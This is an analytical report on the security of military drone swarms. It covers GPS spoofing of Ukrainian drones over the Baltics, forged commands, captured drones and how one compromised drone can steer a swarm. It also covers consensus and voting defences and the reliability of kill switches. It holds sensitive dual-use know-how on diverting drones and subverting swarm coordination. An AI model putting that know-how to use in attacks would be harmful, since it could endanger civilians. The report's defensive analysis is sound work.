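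Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting Ukrainian drones to the Baltic states. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry also blamed Russian electronic warfare and apologised to the Baltic states for what he called unintentional incidents, according to ČT24's *Rusko odklání ukrajinské drony do Pobaltí, zní z Litvy*. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without offering evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Latvia. The Baltic foreign ministers had already rejected such accusations in April, saying their countries had never let anyone use their territory or airspace for attacks on Russia.

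Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026, and that they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 kilometres away. Reuters wrote that he did not explain how Lithuania measured the range, but LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026) says the estimate came from disruptions in aircraft-tracking data. In The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles*, the cybersecurity expert Alexander Litreev called the estimate "quite realistic" because satellite signals are very weak by the time they arrive. Moscow has frequently denied interfering with navigation.

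Even if the figures are exact, they show that Russia can interfere with satellite signals across the region, not that it steered any particular drone. Kuliešius said the interference peaks during Ukrainian drone attacks, when it is strong enough to stop online bus timetables working in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda. That timing fits a plan to send drones into NATO countries, but also an ordinary effort to protect Russian ports. According to Digi24's *Cum încearcă Rusia să testeze vulnerabilitățile țărilor NATO*, which relays a report in The Times, officials believe Russia began interfering with signals in the region to protect its own assets.

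The number of strays also does not show whether Russia diverted them deliberately. Anadolu's *Дроны на чужом небе* (2026) counted at least eight cases in the three Baltic states by June, and The Times estimated at least twelve by August, with Finland included. In a single attack on the port of Primorsk in May, the regional governor said Russia had shot down more than 60 drones. Marek Kohv of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia told Anadolu that Russian interference was a technically plausible cause, but such cases were relatively rare given the scale of the Ukrainian attacks. A dozen strays in about five months could easily be a by-product of Russia's air defence.

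The diversions could also be deliberate. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, argues in UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами* that Russia may have found that a few diverted drones cause much chaos at little cost. Working out who is responsible for each one can take days, giving allies time to blame one another.

In September, Ukrainian electronic warfare may instead have diverted a Russian drone. NATO jets shot down the drone, a Gerbera carrying explosives, over Lithuania. It was the first drone destroyed there. In Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026), Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, says that according to preliminary information the drone was meant for Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course. But UNITED24 Media's *Lithuania’s President Signals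 Russia May Be Sending Drones* reports that he also thought Moscow might be sending drones into the region on purpose.

The diversions continued on the night of 10 November, when authorities detected four drones over the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on north-west Russia. One warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Nobody reported injuries. Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026) adds that Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, while Kyiv says Russian jamming has sent some Ukrainian drones off course.

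False navigation signals don't affect a drone's command link, but that may be of little use for long-range drones, because many of them have no such link. Shaheds have generally flown a preset path, so Russia had no way to call back one that was heading for Belarus. Colonel Kostiantyn Horbachov, who has spent ten years studying and operating drones, told the Kyiv Post that Russia was adding satellite communications to Shaheds so that operators could guide them in flight. An operator could use such a link to stop a stray drone, but Ukraine could also attack the link.

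### Pushed off course or aimed

Most diverted drones drift to one side, and few turn round and fly home. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Vakulina that spoofing has to work gradually. Russia has fitted Shaheds with receivers that resist jamming, but a slowly growing error is harder for them to detect. He thinks this may be why so many end up in Belarus, on Ukraine's northern border, rather than back in Russia.

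Simple geometry supports him. Let T be the drone's target and e the error in its position, meaning the calculated position minus the true one. The autopilot steers until the calculated position matches the target, so the drone really arrives at

arrival point = T − e

If the error in the drone's calculated position has grown to 30 kilometres north by the end of the flight, the drone comes down 30 kilometres south of its target. Over a 300-kilometre flight, this changes its course by about six degrees, and the autopilot's readings are much like those in a crosswind. To make the drone turn round early in the flight, the enemy would have to shift its calculated position past the target, hundreds of kilometres from where it really is. Even a rough record of the drone's speed and flying time would show that it could not have flown that far.

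Drones do sometimes turn round, but for other reasons. Katkov describes a Shahed that enters an area of jamming around its target, loses its satellite signal and flies past. Once outside, it regains the signal and turns back towards the target, then loses the signal again in the same area. It can circle like this until it runs out of fuel or is shot down. Without a signal it also stops correcting for wind, which can push it as much as 5 kilometres off course for every 100 it flies. Katkov warns that this makes it especially dangerous to civilian buildings in its path.

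Bringing a drone down at a chosen place is much harder than making it miss its target. To bring it down at X, the enemy has to create a position error of exactly T − X, where T is the target, so he has to know T. If he thinks the drone is heading for a port when its target is a refinery 50 kilometres away, it will come down 50 kilometres from X. To make it miss, he doesn't need to know the target, since almost any large error will do.

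Shepard and colleagues add that the person sending the false signals has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how its autopilot will react and estimate the path it is trying to follow. They concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult but that fine control "certainly is". They controlled their helicopter only for a short time, and had the advantage of owning it and telling it where to hover.

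These reports from the war therefore document diversion on a large scale, but none shows an enemy choosing the building or unit that a diverted drone then hit. An armed drone that misses its target still endangers people wherever it comes down. But whether the enemy chooses the target matters for the override, because an enemy who has aimed a drone at its owner will also try to block the stop command. An enemy who only wants drones to miss has little reason to block it, since a stopped drone misses too.

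### Forged orders

False commands would let an enemy steer a drone to a target of his choice, which false navigation signals rarely allow. The drone must first accept his messages as its operator's. If the link does not check who is sending, knowing the message format may be enough. If it does check, he needs a secret key or a flaw in the check. He can then give any order the operator could, including a new target. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) called for technical steps to secure the radio signals that guide and control unmanned aircraft, so that nobody could hijack one and use it as a weapon of terror.

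Drones have obeyed the wrong sender, but only by accident, as the Global Hawk did in 1999. The diversions over Ukraine and the Baltic did not need forged orders, and the reports of them do not mention any.

Once a drone accepts orders from both its operator and an enemy, the effect of a stop command depends on which order takes priority. If the drone follows the latest order, the enemy can cancel the operator's stop with another message, at least until the drone has landed or fallen. If a stop can't be cancelled, the operator needs to get only one message through, but so does an enemy who just wants the drones out of the air. An enemy with full access might also change the keys, so that the drone rejects everything the operator sends.

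### Captured drones

Diversion brings down many drones, and an enemy needs no skill with radio signals to capture one that crashes nearby. Some land in fair condition, as the RQ-170 did. The enemy can then take his time studying the software, which may show him how the drone navigates, recognises a genuine order and responds to losing its link. The keys may be more useful to him. If every drone in the fleet checks orders with the same secret key that the operator uses to make them, one captured drone could let the enemy forge orders to all the others. Designers can avoid this weakness by using digital signatures, which a drone can check with only a public key.

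The enemy can also fly a captured drone again. Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia is stockpiling captured Ukrainian drones, possibly for an attack on a NATO country that would look like Ukraine's work. There is no report of such an attack. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said there was no reason to speculate about individual scenarios, but he wanted NATO to prepare for various forms of Russian disinformation.

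The enemy could carry out such an attack without the keys by replacing the drone's control electronics and keeping the airframe, which investigators would find in the wreckage. A stop command from Ukraine would not work on that drone, because the part that received it would be gone. Drones still in Ukrainian hands would still respond to their operators, unless the enemy had found a key or a flaw that let him interfere with them too.

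### The operator's own equipment

An enemy who gets into the control station's computers, through malicious software or a person with access, can send orders from the right transmitter with the right keys. No check on the drone can distinguish these orders from the operator's, so he may gain control of every drone that the station controls. He could instead change only what the operator sees, so that a swarm heading for the wrong village appears to be on course.

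The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, raised this weakness in a letter to the hearing at which Humphreys testified. It wrote that a regulator has to certify the complete system, including the data link and the security of the ground control station, and not just the aircraft. The union was writing about civilian airspace, but its point applies even more to a swarm, where one station may control dozens of armed drones.

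An enemy who compromises a supplier could alter the software before the drones reach the army, or slip a change into a later update. The drones might then pass every test and behave differently only at a certain place or on a certain signal. The change could also keep the drones from responding to a stop command they receive.

If an enemy compromises the control station or the drone's software, an override that runs through it is useless. The operator therefore needs a stop that bypasses the drone's own program and a second transmitter that does not depend on the station.

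Forged orders or a compromised station could in principle give an enemy command of a whole swarm, but there seems to be no publicly documented case of this. The 38 drones that crossed into Belarus in two days came from large salvoes, but nobody was commanding them as a group once they had strayed. The University of Texas team took over only one helicopter. The lack of a case is only weak evidence that swarms are safe. Swarms in combat usually have three drones, so an enemy has had few chances to take a large one, and an army that lost a swarm this way would have good reason to keep quiet.

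## How one compromised drone can steer the others

An enemy who controls one drone, through a stolen key or a false satellite position, may be able to use it to steer the rest of the swarm. Each drone works out its next movement from what its neighbours report, so one false report can change the course of drones the enemy doesn't control.

### Losing a member and being misled by one

A swarm without a leader can keep working after losing any one drone, because every drone carries its own copy of the task. If one of ten crashes, the other nine still have the goal and one another's positions. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, which compares ways for robots to reach joint decisions, and *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2017) both count this among the advantages of a swarm.

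A swarm without a leader is also harder to stop, because the operator cannot end the mission by bringing down one drone. The stop command has to reach all of them. If the swarm had a leader, the operator would need to stop only that drone, but an enemy who captured it could command the whole group.

Spare drones help a swarm when a member drops out, but much less when a member stays in the group and sends false data. According to *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, a swarm tolerates failures that do not influence other robots' behaviour, but it may fail at its task when a faulty or malicious member can disrupt the others.

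### Five drones and one false heading

In an example swarm of five drones, each drone receives the headings of all the others. Four are honest, meaning they follow their program and report truthfully, and they are flying due north (0 degrees). The fifth is compromised and always reports due east (90 degrees). In each round, every honest drone takes the average of all five headings as its new course.

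In the first round the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 90) / 5 = 18 degrees. In the next, the honest drones report 18 and the fifth still reports 90, which gives 32.4. Every round removes a fifth of the remaining difference, so after t rounds the honest drones fly at

heading = 90 · (1 − 0.8^t)

That is about 60 degrees after five rounds and 80 after ten. Although the honest drones are in the majority throughout, they end up on the false course because they are the only ones that adjust.

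A larger swarm still turns, but it takes longer. A swarm of 50 drones, one of them compromised, needs 35 rounds to turn halfway towards east, or 35 seconds if the drones exchange headings once a second.

Real swarms also steer towards a destination, which limits the damage. If each honest drone gives 20% weight to its own course to the destination, still 0 degrees, and 80% to the group's average, the heading settles at 40 degrees instead of 90. With equal weights it settles at 15 degrees. Giving more weight to the destination loosens the formation, since the drones respond less to one another.

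### What simulated attacks have found

Yao and colleagues looked for this weakness in two widely cited swarm control programs, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. In their simulations, one drone receives a false satellite position, with an error too small for most defences to flag, and passes it on. A neighbouring drone's software then calculates that the formation is stretching and steers that drone to close the gap, which sends it into an obstacle or another drone. The drone with the false position doesn't crash, so investigators examining the wreckage would probably find nothing wrong with it.

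The team simulated 100 missions for each combination of control program, swarm size and size of error. In each mission, a search program looked for a way to make another drone collide or get stuck. The lower figure in each range below is for the smaller error.

| Control program | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 28–49% of missions | 42–65% | 83–94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 61–75% | 87–99% | 97–100% |

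These are the missions in which the search found at least one weakness. An enemy who had to guess would do much worse. In one comparison with five drones, a random search succeeded in 8% of missions and a guided search in 49%. The simulated attacker also knew the route and the control program, and the simulation had no wind.

Drones running the Olfati-Saber program can still collide, even though it gives avoiding collisions priority over keeping formation. They may stop in front of an obstacle, boxed in by their neighbours, and another drone can then run into them. An earlier version of the search found no weakness in this program, although it found one in 21–74% of missions with Vicsek. If an army tests its swarm and finds no weakness, the reason may be a poor test.

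An enemy may be able to steer a swarm without sending it any messages. *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak, 2020) simulates guard drones that circle a target by keeping a set distance from it and moving away from their nearest neighbour. The guards exchange no messages and cannot tell intruders from members of the swarm. In the simulation, intruders flew in among the guards and herded them aside, which opened a gap in the ring. These intruders came from outside the swarm, but a captured guard could presumably do the same.

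The study tested 3,024 combinations of settings three times each. The widest gap averaged between 6% and 23% of the circle, depending on the number of guards and intruders. Two intruders opened a gap of 23.5% in a ring of eight guards, but only 6.5% in a ring of 64. When the guards moved twice as far to keep apart from each other as to keep their distance from the target, the intruders never opened a gap.

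A larger swarm was therefore safer in this study and more vulnerable in the one by Yao and colleagues. Crowding probably explains both results, because it leaves little room to herd the guards but also little room for drones passing an obstacle to avoid one another. Wolf and colleagues did not record collisions, so the guards in their crowded rings may have collided too.

### Discarding the extremes

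LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a defence that needs very little computing. The designer chooses a number F, the largest number of compromised neighbours that a drone should be able to withstand. In each round, an honest drone does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
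3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
4. It averages the rest, including its own value.

With F = 1, this keeps the four honest drones on course. Each is at 0 and discards the false 90, the only value above its own. No value is below its own, so the remaining values are all 0, and their average is 0 in this round and every later one.

The aim is resilient consensus, in which the honest drones agree on one value within the range of their starting values, whatever the compromised drones send. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that no drone has to work out which of its neighbours are compromised.

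The compromised drone keeps a little influence even with the discard rule. If four honest drones start at headings of 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees and the compromised one reports 90, plain averaging would turn them all to 20.4 degrees in one round. With the discard rule they settle at 4 degrees, although the average of their own headings was 3. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that honest drones never leave the range of their starting headings as long as none of them has more than F compromised neighbours.

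In a simulated network of 14 members, the best-connected member was malicious. When the others used plain averaging, it pulled them out of their starting range and kept them from agreeing. When they used the discard rule, they stayed in that range and agreed.

### How many compromised drones a swarm can withstand

Staying within the range does not guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight drones in two groups of four. Each drone hears the other three in its own group and two from the other group, and F is 2. If one group is flying north and the other east, every drone discards the two outside headings as extreme and averages only its own group's. The swarm stays split permanently, even though no drone is compromised and the network has many links.

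To rule this out, the network needs a property called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone that hears directly from at least r drones outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that new information then always gets into at least one of the two groups, which prevents a stalemate.

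If no honest drone has more than F compromised neighbours, (2F+1)-robustness guarantees resilient consensus. To see why, suppose a drone hears 2F + 1 drones outside its group, all with lower headings than its own. At most F of them are compromised, so at least F + 1 are honest. The drone discards at most F low values, so it keeps at least one honest value from outside, which pulls its heading towards the other group.

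For F = 1, the network must be 3-robust. Five drones that all hear one another are enough, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each of which hears at least three drones outside the group. For F = 2, the network must be 5-robust, which takes at least nine drones. Eight drones could be split into two groups of four, and each drone would then hear only four drones outside its own group.

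A swarm that falls short of this guarantee may still be safe. LeBlanc and colleagues also give exact conditions for a fixed total of F compromised drones. When every drone hears every other, smaller swarms can meet these conditions. The size required depends on whether a compromised drone sends the same false value to everyone or different values to different neighbours.

| Compromised drones | Smallest swarm if all receive the same false value | Smallest swarm if neighbours receive different false values | Smallest swarm that is (2F+1)-robust |
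|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

The difference matters for the three-drone swarms now in combat. Suppose two honest drones are at 0 and 10 degrees, with F = 1. If the third sends 60 to both, they still reach agreement at 10. If it sends −50 to the drone at 0 and 60 to the drone at 10, each receives one value above its own and one below, discards both and stays where it is, so they never agree. This attack is harder over a radio broadcast that all members receive than over separate links.

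The (2F+1) condition is more useful in large swarms, where each drone receives messages only from those nearby. F is then the maximum number of compromised drones among any honest drone's neighbours, so the swarm as a whole can contain more than F.

Jamming weakens the protection by cutting links. If each of nine fully connected drones stops hearing two of the others, the network may be only 3-robust, which guarantees protection against one compromised drone instead of two. Short interruptions do less harm. In another simulation with the 14 members, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest members still reached agreement, but more slowly.

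Checking whether a network is robust enough is also hard, because the definition covers every pair of groups. For 25 drones, the most that Swarmer has tested together, there are about 424 billion pairs. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) proposes a test that takes less computation, based on the smallest number of neighbours that any uncompromised robot has. Drones would need a test like this because their network changes as they fly.

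### Voting a member out

The discard rule leaves the compromised drone in the swarm. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have tried to exclude such members with a shared ledger, or blockchain, a record that every robot holds a copy of and none can rewrite alone. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, took up the idea because work on robot swarms had virtually ignored security. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for a member that is faulty or malicious.)

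*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm in which robots lose tokens for false reports. The robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the share that is white. To submit an estimate, a robot must deposit tokens. It earns tokens if its estimate is close to the group's and nothing if it is far off. A robot that keeps submitting wrong estimates runs out of tokens and can no longer take part.

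Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested this method in simulated swarms that robots could join during the task. The robots estimated the share of white tiles, which was actually 25%. The method coped when robots that always reported 0% joined a healthy group of eight one at a time, but it failed when half the group was bad from the start. The shared estimate then fell towards zero, and the method rejected honest newcomers because their correct reports were more than ten percentage points away from it. Robots that always reported nine points below the average stayed within this limit and also dragged the estimate down.

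Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot lists the members it suspects, using its own criteria, which the others cannot see. A robot that appears on at least half the lists has to leave. Newcomers may vote only after submitting a certain number of valid estimates.

This probation made a large difference. In the hardest test, the researchers started with 12 honest robots, added two bad ones after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and added two more whenever the swarm expelled a member. When newcomers could vote after submitting one estimate, they expelled honest robots, and the bad share rose as high as 100%. When newcomers had to submit ten first, the bad share still reached 80% but ended below a third. However, the researchers added no bad robots in the last 15 minutes, so the swarm recovered only after the attack had ended. Each result comes from ten simulated runs,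 and single runs with eight real robots had similar outcomes.

The vote also removed honest robots. Some had driven over an unusual patch of floor, so their estimates were correct for that patch but far from the average. The voting criteria also counted near-identical estimates as a sign of collusion, even though honest robots' estimates become near-identical as they approach the right answer.

The method looks too slow for attack drones. The robots reviewed one another about every eight minutes, unless the ledger's program triggered an earlier review. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers about 7 kilometres in that time. Once the others have voted a drone out, they no longer follow it, but it is still in the air with its warhead and somebody has to stop it.

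### What these defences miss

Discarding and voting both depend on finding drones that differ from the rest, so neither helps when all the drones have the same false data. If a false satellite signal shifts every drone's estimated position by the same amount, the drones still agree with each other, so they keep their formation and miss the target together. A drone that still has the right position, perhaps from a camera, becomes the outlier, and the others discard its value.

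In a related attack described by Yao and colleagues, only one drone has a false position, but it reports that same position to all the others. Defences that look for drones sending conflicting reports to different neighbours therefore don't detect it. Yao and colleagues recommend that each drone compare its satellite position with readings from its other sensors, a check that doesn't depend on its neighbours.

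The designer also has to choose F before the flight, and the enemy may capture more than F drones. Suppose F is 1 and two of the five drones are compromised and report 90 degrees. Each of the three honest drones discards one false value and averages the other with the three honest headings. They turn 22.5 degrees in the first round and reach 69 after five, further than a single compromised drone turned the group with no defence. With F = 2 they would stay on course, but in a swarm of five, a drone in the middle of the range would then discard everything its neighbours send. If the enemy controls three of the five, no choice of F guarantees that the other two will agree, and the enemy has the majority in a vote.

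All these limits are counted in identities, and one captured drone may be able to pose as several, which is called a Sybil attack. Zakir and colleagues make this harder by putting newcomers on probation and limiting how many can join for each robot that leaves. An army has an easier remedy because it knows the members of its swarm before launch. If it gives each drone its own key, a captured drone gives the enemy only one identity, which works until the army withdraws that key.

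The defences can also discard correct information when there is no enemy. Suppose the fifth drone in the example has not been compromised and turns to 90 degrees because its camera has detected a power line ahead. The other four discard its heading as they would a false one, and fly on towards the line.

LeBlanc and colleagues note that under plain averaging, one member can bring all the others to its own value by never changing it. An operator could steer a whole swarm this way through one leader drone, but the discard rule also blocks this, because it cannot distinguish the leader from an enemy's drone. Appointing more leaders may not be enough. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) shows that even in a robust network, the other members will not necessarily follow F + 1 leaders picked at random, because too few of these members may receive values directly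 from enough leaders.

Averaging is a poor way to spread a stop command. If one drone receives a genuine command and starts to land, its height and speed differ from the other drones', so its neighbours discard those values. If it instead relays the operator's digitally signed message, each neighbour can check the message independently, and one uncompromised drone is enough to pass it on.

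## How a stop command works, from the operator's decision to the drone

To stop a drone, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out which drone is at fault and decide what to do. The command then has to leave the transmitter, reach the drone and take effect, and the operator needs to know that it worked. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) gives a detailed account of this chain for an override that the US Army Research Laboratory built for its own swarm tests.

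The laboratory's rules called for one safety observer and one operator for every drone in the air, or 16 people for eight drones. The laboratory wanted a single person to be able to stop one drone or all of them. It accepted that a stopped drone would crash, because it considered a crash better than a drone flying away.

Each drone carries an air unit with its own radio, small computer, battery and relay (an electrically controlled switch). The relay sits in the power supply of the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable in the air. When the air unit receives a stop command, it opens the relay, which cuts power to the flight controller. The ground station has a numbered switch for each of the eight drones, one that stops them all and one that restores power to them all.

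### Noticing the fault and finding the drone

The stop-all switch is for two situations. With several drones in the air, the test team may see that one has gone wrong without knowing which. Marshall and Everson were even more concerned that several might fail at once, faster than the team could respond.

Two lights on the ground station show, for each drone, whether its air unit is responding and whether it has carried out a stop. Neither shows whether the drone is flying correctly. The operator knows which drones will probably respond to a stop command, but has to notice a fault by eye or on another screen. The operator then has to match the faulty drone in the sky to its number on the panel.

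Newer designs collect more information. In *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a research platform from the Swiss university EPFL, a dashboard shows each drone's battery voltage and communication delay, and whether its programs are running. The operator can give orders to one drone or to the whole swarm. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each drone reduce its sensor readings to three entries, for navigation, propulsion and communication, each rated nominal, degraded or failed. The drones would use these ratings to take over one another's tasks, but a display could also show the ratings to the operator.

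Such data would help an operator find a drone with a failing motor, but would be less useful for spotting a healthy drone heading for the wrong village, since all three ratings could be nominal.

An operator who is unsure which drone is at fault has to choose between stopping one and stopping all. Suppose there are eight drones and the operator is 80% sure that number 5 is the runaway. Stopping all of them loses eight drones. Stopping number 5 first, and the rest only if the runaway is still flying, loses 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 drones on average, but carries a 20% chance of whatever harm the runaway does in the meantime. The operator should stop them all immediately if that harm would be worse than losing 28 drones. A runaway would not do that much harm at a light show over an empty field, but an armed drone near a town easily could.

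An operator probably takes much longer to decide on a stop than the electronics take to carry it out. If the operator needs five seconds to notice the fault, three to identify the drone and two to decide, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres before the operator touches the switch. A radio and relay that together take a quarter of a second add less than 4 metres. These times are illustrative, but if real ones are similar, a clearer display would often help more than a faster radio.

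### From the switch to the drone

The Army ground station transmits about seven times a second and repeats a stop command for as long as that command's switch is on. The stop-all switch takes priority over every other switch, including the one that restores power. To use it, the operator does not have to select any drones first, a step the pilot in Melbourne missed.

On the bench, Marshall and Everson connected all eight air units, with indicator lights in place of the relays. Each unit responded within a fraction of a second, even when the operator turned on several switches at once. In the field they used three units, one on a drone 7 metres from the ground station and two that switched lights 28 metres away. In a second test, they drove a unit in the cab of a truck to the far end of the field, 664 metres away.

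The link held over that distance, apart from several interruptions of no more than a few seconds, which stopped after the team adjusted the ground antenna. The field was 664 metres long, so the test did not measure the link's maximum range. The team expected a better connection to a drone in the air than to a truck on the ground, but did not test this.

The team also found that the radio's standard message format was so long that replies from several drones could fill its memory and crash it, a risk that grew with the number of drones. If the ground radio crashed, the operator could not send a stop command until it was restarted. The team solved this by shortening every message to a single byte, which reduces traffic but leaves no room for a digital signature. They recommend a different radio for more than eight drones.

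American missile and drone test ranges have stricter rules for their flight termination systems, which end a vehicle's flight before it can endanger people or property outside the test area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) requires the signal to be at least 12 decibels, or about 16 times, stronger than the receiver needs to work reliably, across 95% of the directions around the vehicle. The receiver must also accept an "arm" command before it will accept the command to terminate, so one stray or garbled message should not bring the vehicle down. The Army's air unit acts on a single message, so it is less likely to miss a stop command but more likely to stop a drone by mistake.

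### Taking effect, and confirming it

In the field test, the drone stood on the ground with its rotors turning. The stop command cut power to its flight controller within a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds more because the motors' speed controllers had a separate power supply. Marshall and Everson thought this delay was probably acceptable for their purpose. According to the Range Commanders Council, most ranges accept a delay of 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination, a tenth of the delay in the test. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers about 37 metres in 2.5 seconds.

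The tests don't show how the drone would move during that time, because the team never stopped one in flight. They also didn't measure the range to a drone in the air, and they never had more than one air unit on a real drone. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the results show that the system can work but not how often it would fail.

When the operator stopped all eight units at once, they stopped without delay, but their confirmations sometimes arrived late. The ground radio could not take in all the replies and might receive only four of the eight in one round, apparently at random. The team considered the delay acceptable, and for eight drones it probably is. But if the radio could take in only four replies per round, 100 drones would need at least 25 rounds, or almost four seconds, to confirm a stop. An operator who sees dozens of drones apparently failing to respond may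 take more drastic action than necessary.

A confirmation from this system also does not prove that the motors have lost power. The published program signals the relay to open and then sends the confirmation without measuring whether the power is off. If the relay stuck closed, the operator would still see the confirmation light while the drone flew on. A current sensor on the motor supply would be better evidence, as would a separate radar or camera that showed the drone coming down.

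### Why the override needs its own hardware

The laboratory's drones already had failsafes in their flight control software, but the laboratory still thought a drone could leave the test area. A failsafe inside the flight controller may not work if the controller has frozen, and an enemy who has altered the controller's software may have altered the failsafe too. The Army's air unit has its own battery, radio and program, so it can work in both cases.

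A separate unit can also fail. The Army's unit has one radio, one battery and one relay, and the failure of any of them can prevent a stop. If the unit loses power or its link, the relay stays closed and the drone keeps flying. The drone's light on the ground station goes out after about two seconds without a reply, which gives the operator some warning.

The Range Commanders Council does not allow a single failure to disable a flight termination system. The standard solution is to install two sets of active parts, each with its own power source, and mount the sets apart so that the same damage is unlikely to destroy both. Passive parts, such as antennas, need no duplicate. The system must also work if any other system on the vehicle fails, and a vehicle that pilots itself needs a radio link used only for termination.

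The rules are less strict for some remotely piloted vehicles with an autopilot, which need only one independent termination path if the ordinary control link can also order a termination. The independent path then has priority. For a swarm of small drones, this arrangement would save weight and money and protect reasonably well against accidents. It is weaker against an enemy, who may have taken over the ordinary link, leaving only the independent path working.

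Giacomossi and colleagues separate the hardware at a different point, between the program that coordinates the swarm and a safety monitor that checks its orders and can overrule them. They treat the program as untrusted because its behaviour is too hard to predict for anyone to certify it as safe. The monitor has its own wiring to the flight computer, so a flood of messages on the drone's main data network cannot block it. If a motor fails, the monitor should detect the fault and limit the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds. For more serious faults, it orders the drone to return to base or make an emergency landing.

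They also calculate how good the monitor would have to be. They assume that a flight computer has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor has an undetected hardware failure of its own once in 100 million. The target is less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. If C is the share of flight-computer faults that the monitor catches, then

0.0001 · (1 − C) + 0.00000001 < 0.0000001

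This gives C > 0.9991, so the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the flight computer's faults. If the computer failed ten times as often, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.991%. These failure rates are assumed, because the team has built no hardware and flown no tests. The design is for drones of more than 10 kilograms, which excludes many of the small drones that armies might use in swarms.

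The monitor is independent of the swarm program but, unlike the Army's relay, needs a working flight computer to carry out its commands. However, the monitor can react to a fault before anyone notices it, while the Army's unit does nothing until somebody turns a switch.

Toumieh and colleagues' platform relies on software to make a drone land if it leaves a set area or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Six of their drones flew indoors for a total of about two hours without a collision. That may be enough for a laboratory, where the worst outcome is usually a broken drone, but not for an armed swarm.

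### How reliable each override has to be

An override that rarely fails on a single drone can fail quite often on at least one drone in a swarm. If each drone's override works with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that all n drones stop is pⁿ. The table shows this chance for four swarm sizes, from three drones, the usual number in combat, to 690, the number Swarmer designed its software for.

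| Drones in the swarm | Each override works 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 25 | 78% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 690 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |

For a swarm of 100, a 99% chance of stopping every drone requires an override that fails on each drone only once in 10,000 attempts. Whether the operator needs every drone to stop depends on the mission. If the override works 99.9% of the time on each drone, an average of 0.1 drones would fly on. That number is small, but it matters if each drone carries a warhead and can take over the others' targets.

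Failures may not be independent, because the overrides are copies of one design. Suppose an override works 99.9% of the time and every failure comes from a software flaw that affects all the copies at once. All 100 drones would then stop 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% in the table, and none would stop the other 0.1% of the time.

Repeating the stop command helps when individual messages are lost at random. If a drone misses one message in ten, and the misses are independent, it misses three in a row once in 1,000 times. But repetition doesn't help if the drone's receiver or relay is broken. In the next table, 100 drones each miss 10% of messages, and the last column adds a fault in one air unit out of 1,000.

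| Times the operator's station sends the command | All 100 stop if every air unit works | All 100 stop if one air unit in 1,000 is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | almost never |
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | practically always | 90% |

At the Army system's rate, sending the command five times takes less than a second, so missed messages are easy to fix. After that, only better or duplicate hardware can make the stop more reliable. Two independent air units that each work 99% of the time would together work 99.99% of the time if either could stop the drone. However, either could also cause a false stop, which would roughly double that risk.

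The assumption behind the second table does not hold under jamming, which can block every repetition of the stop command to every drone for as long as the jamming lasts. The outcome then depends on how the drones behave without a link.

### Proving it

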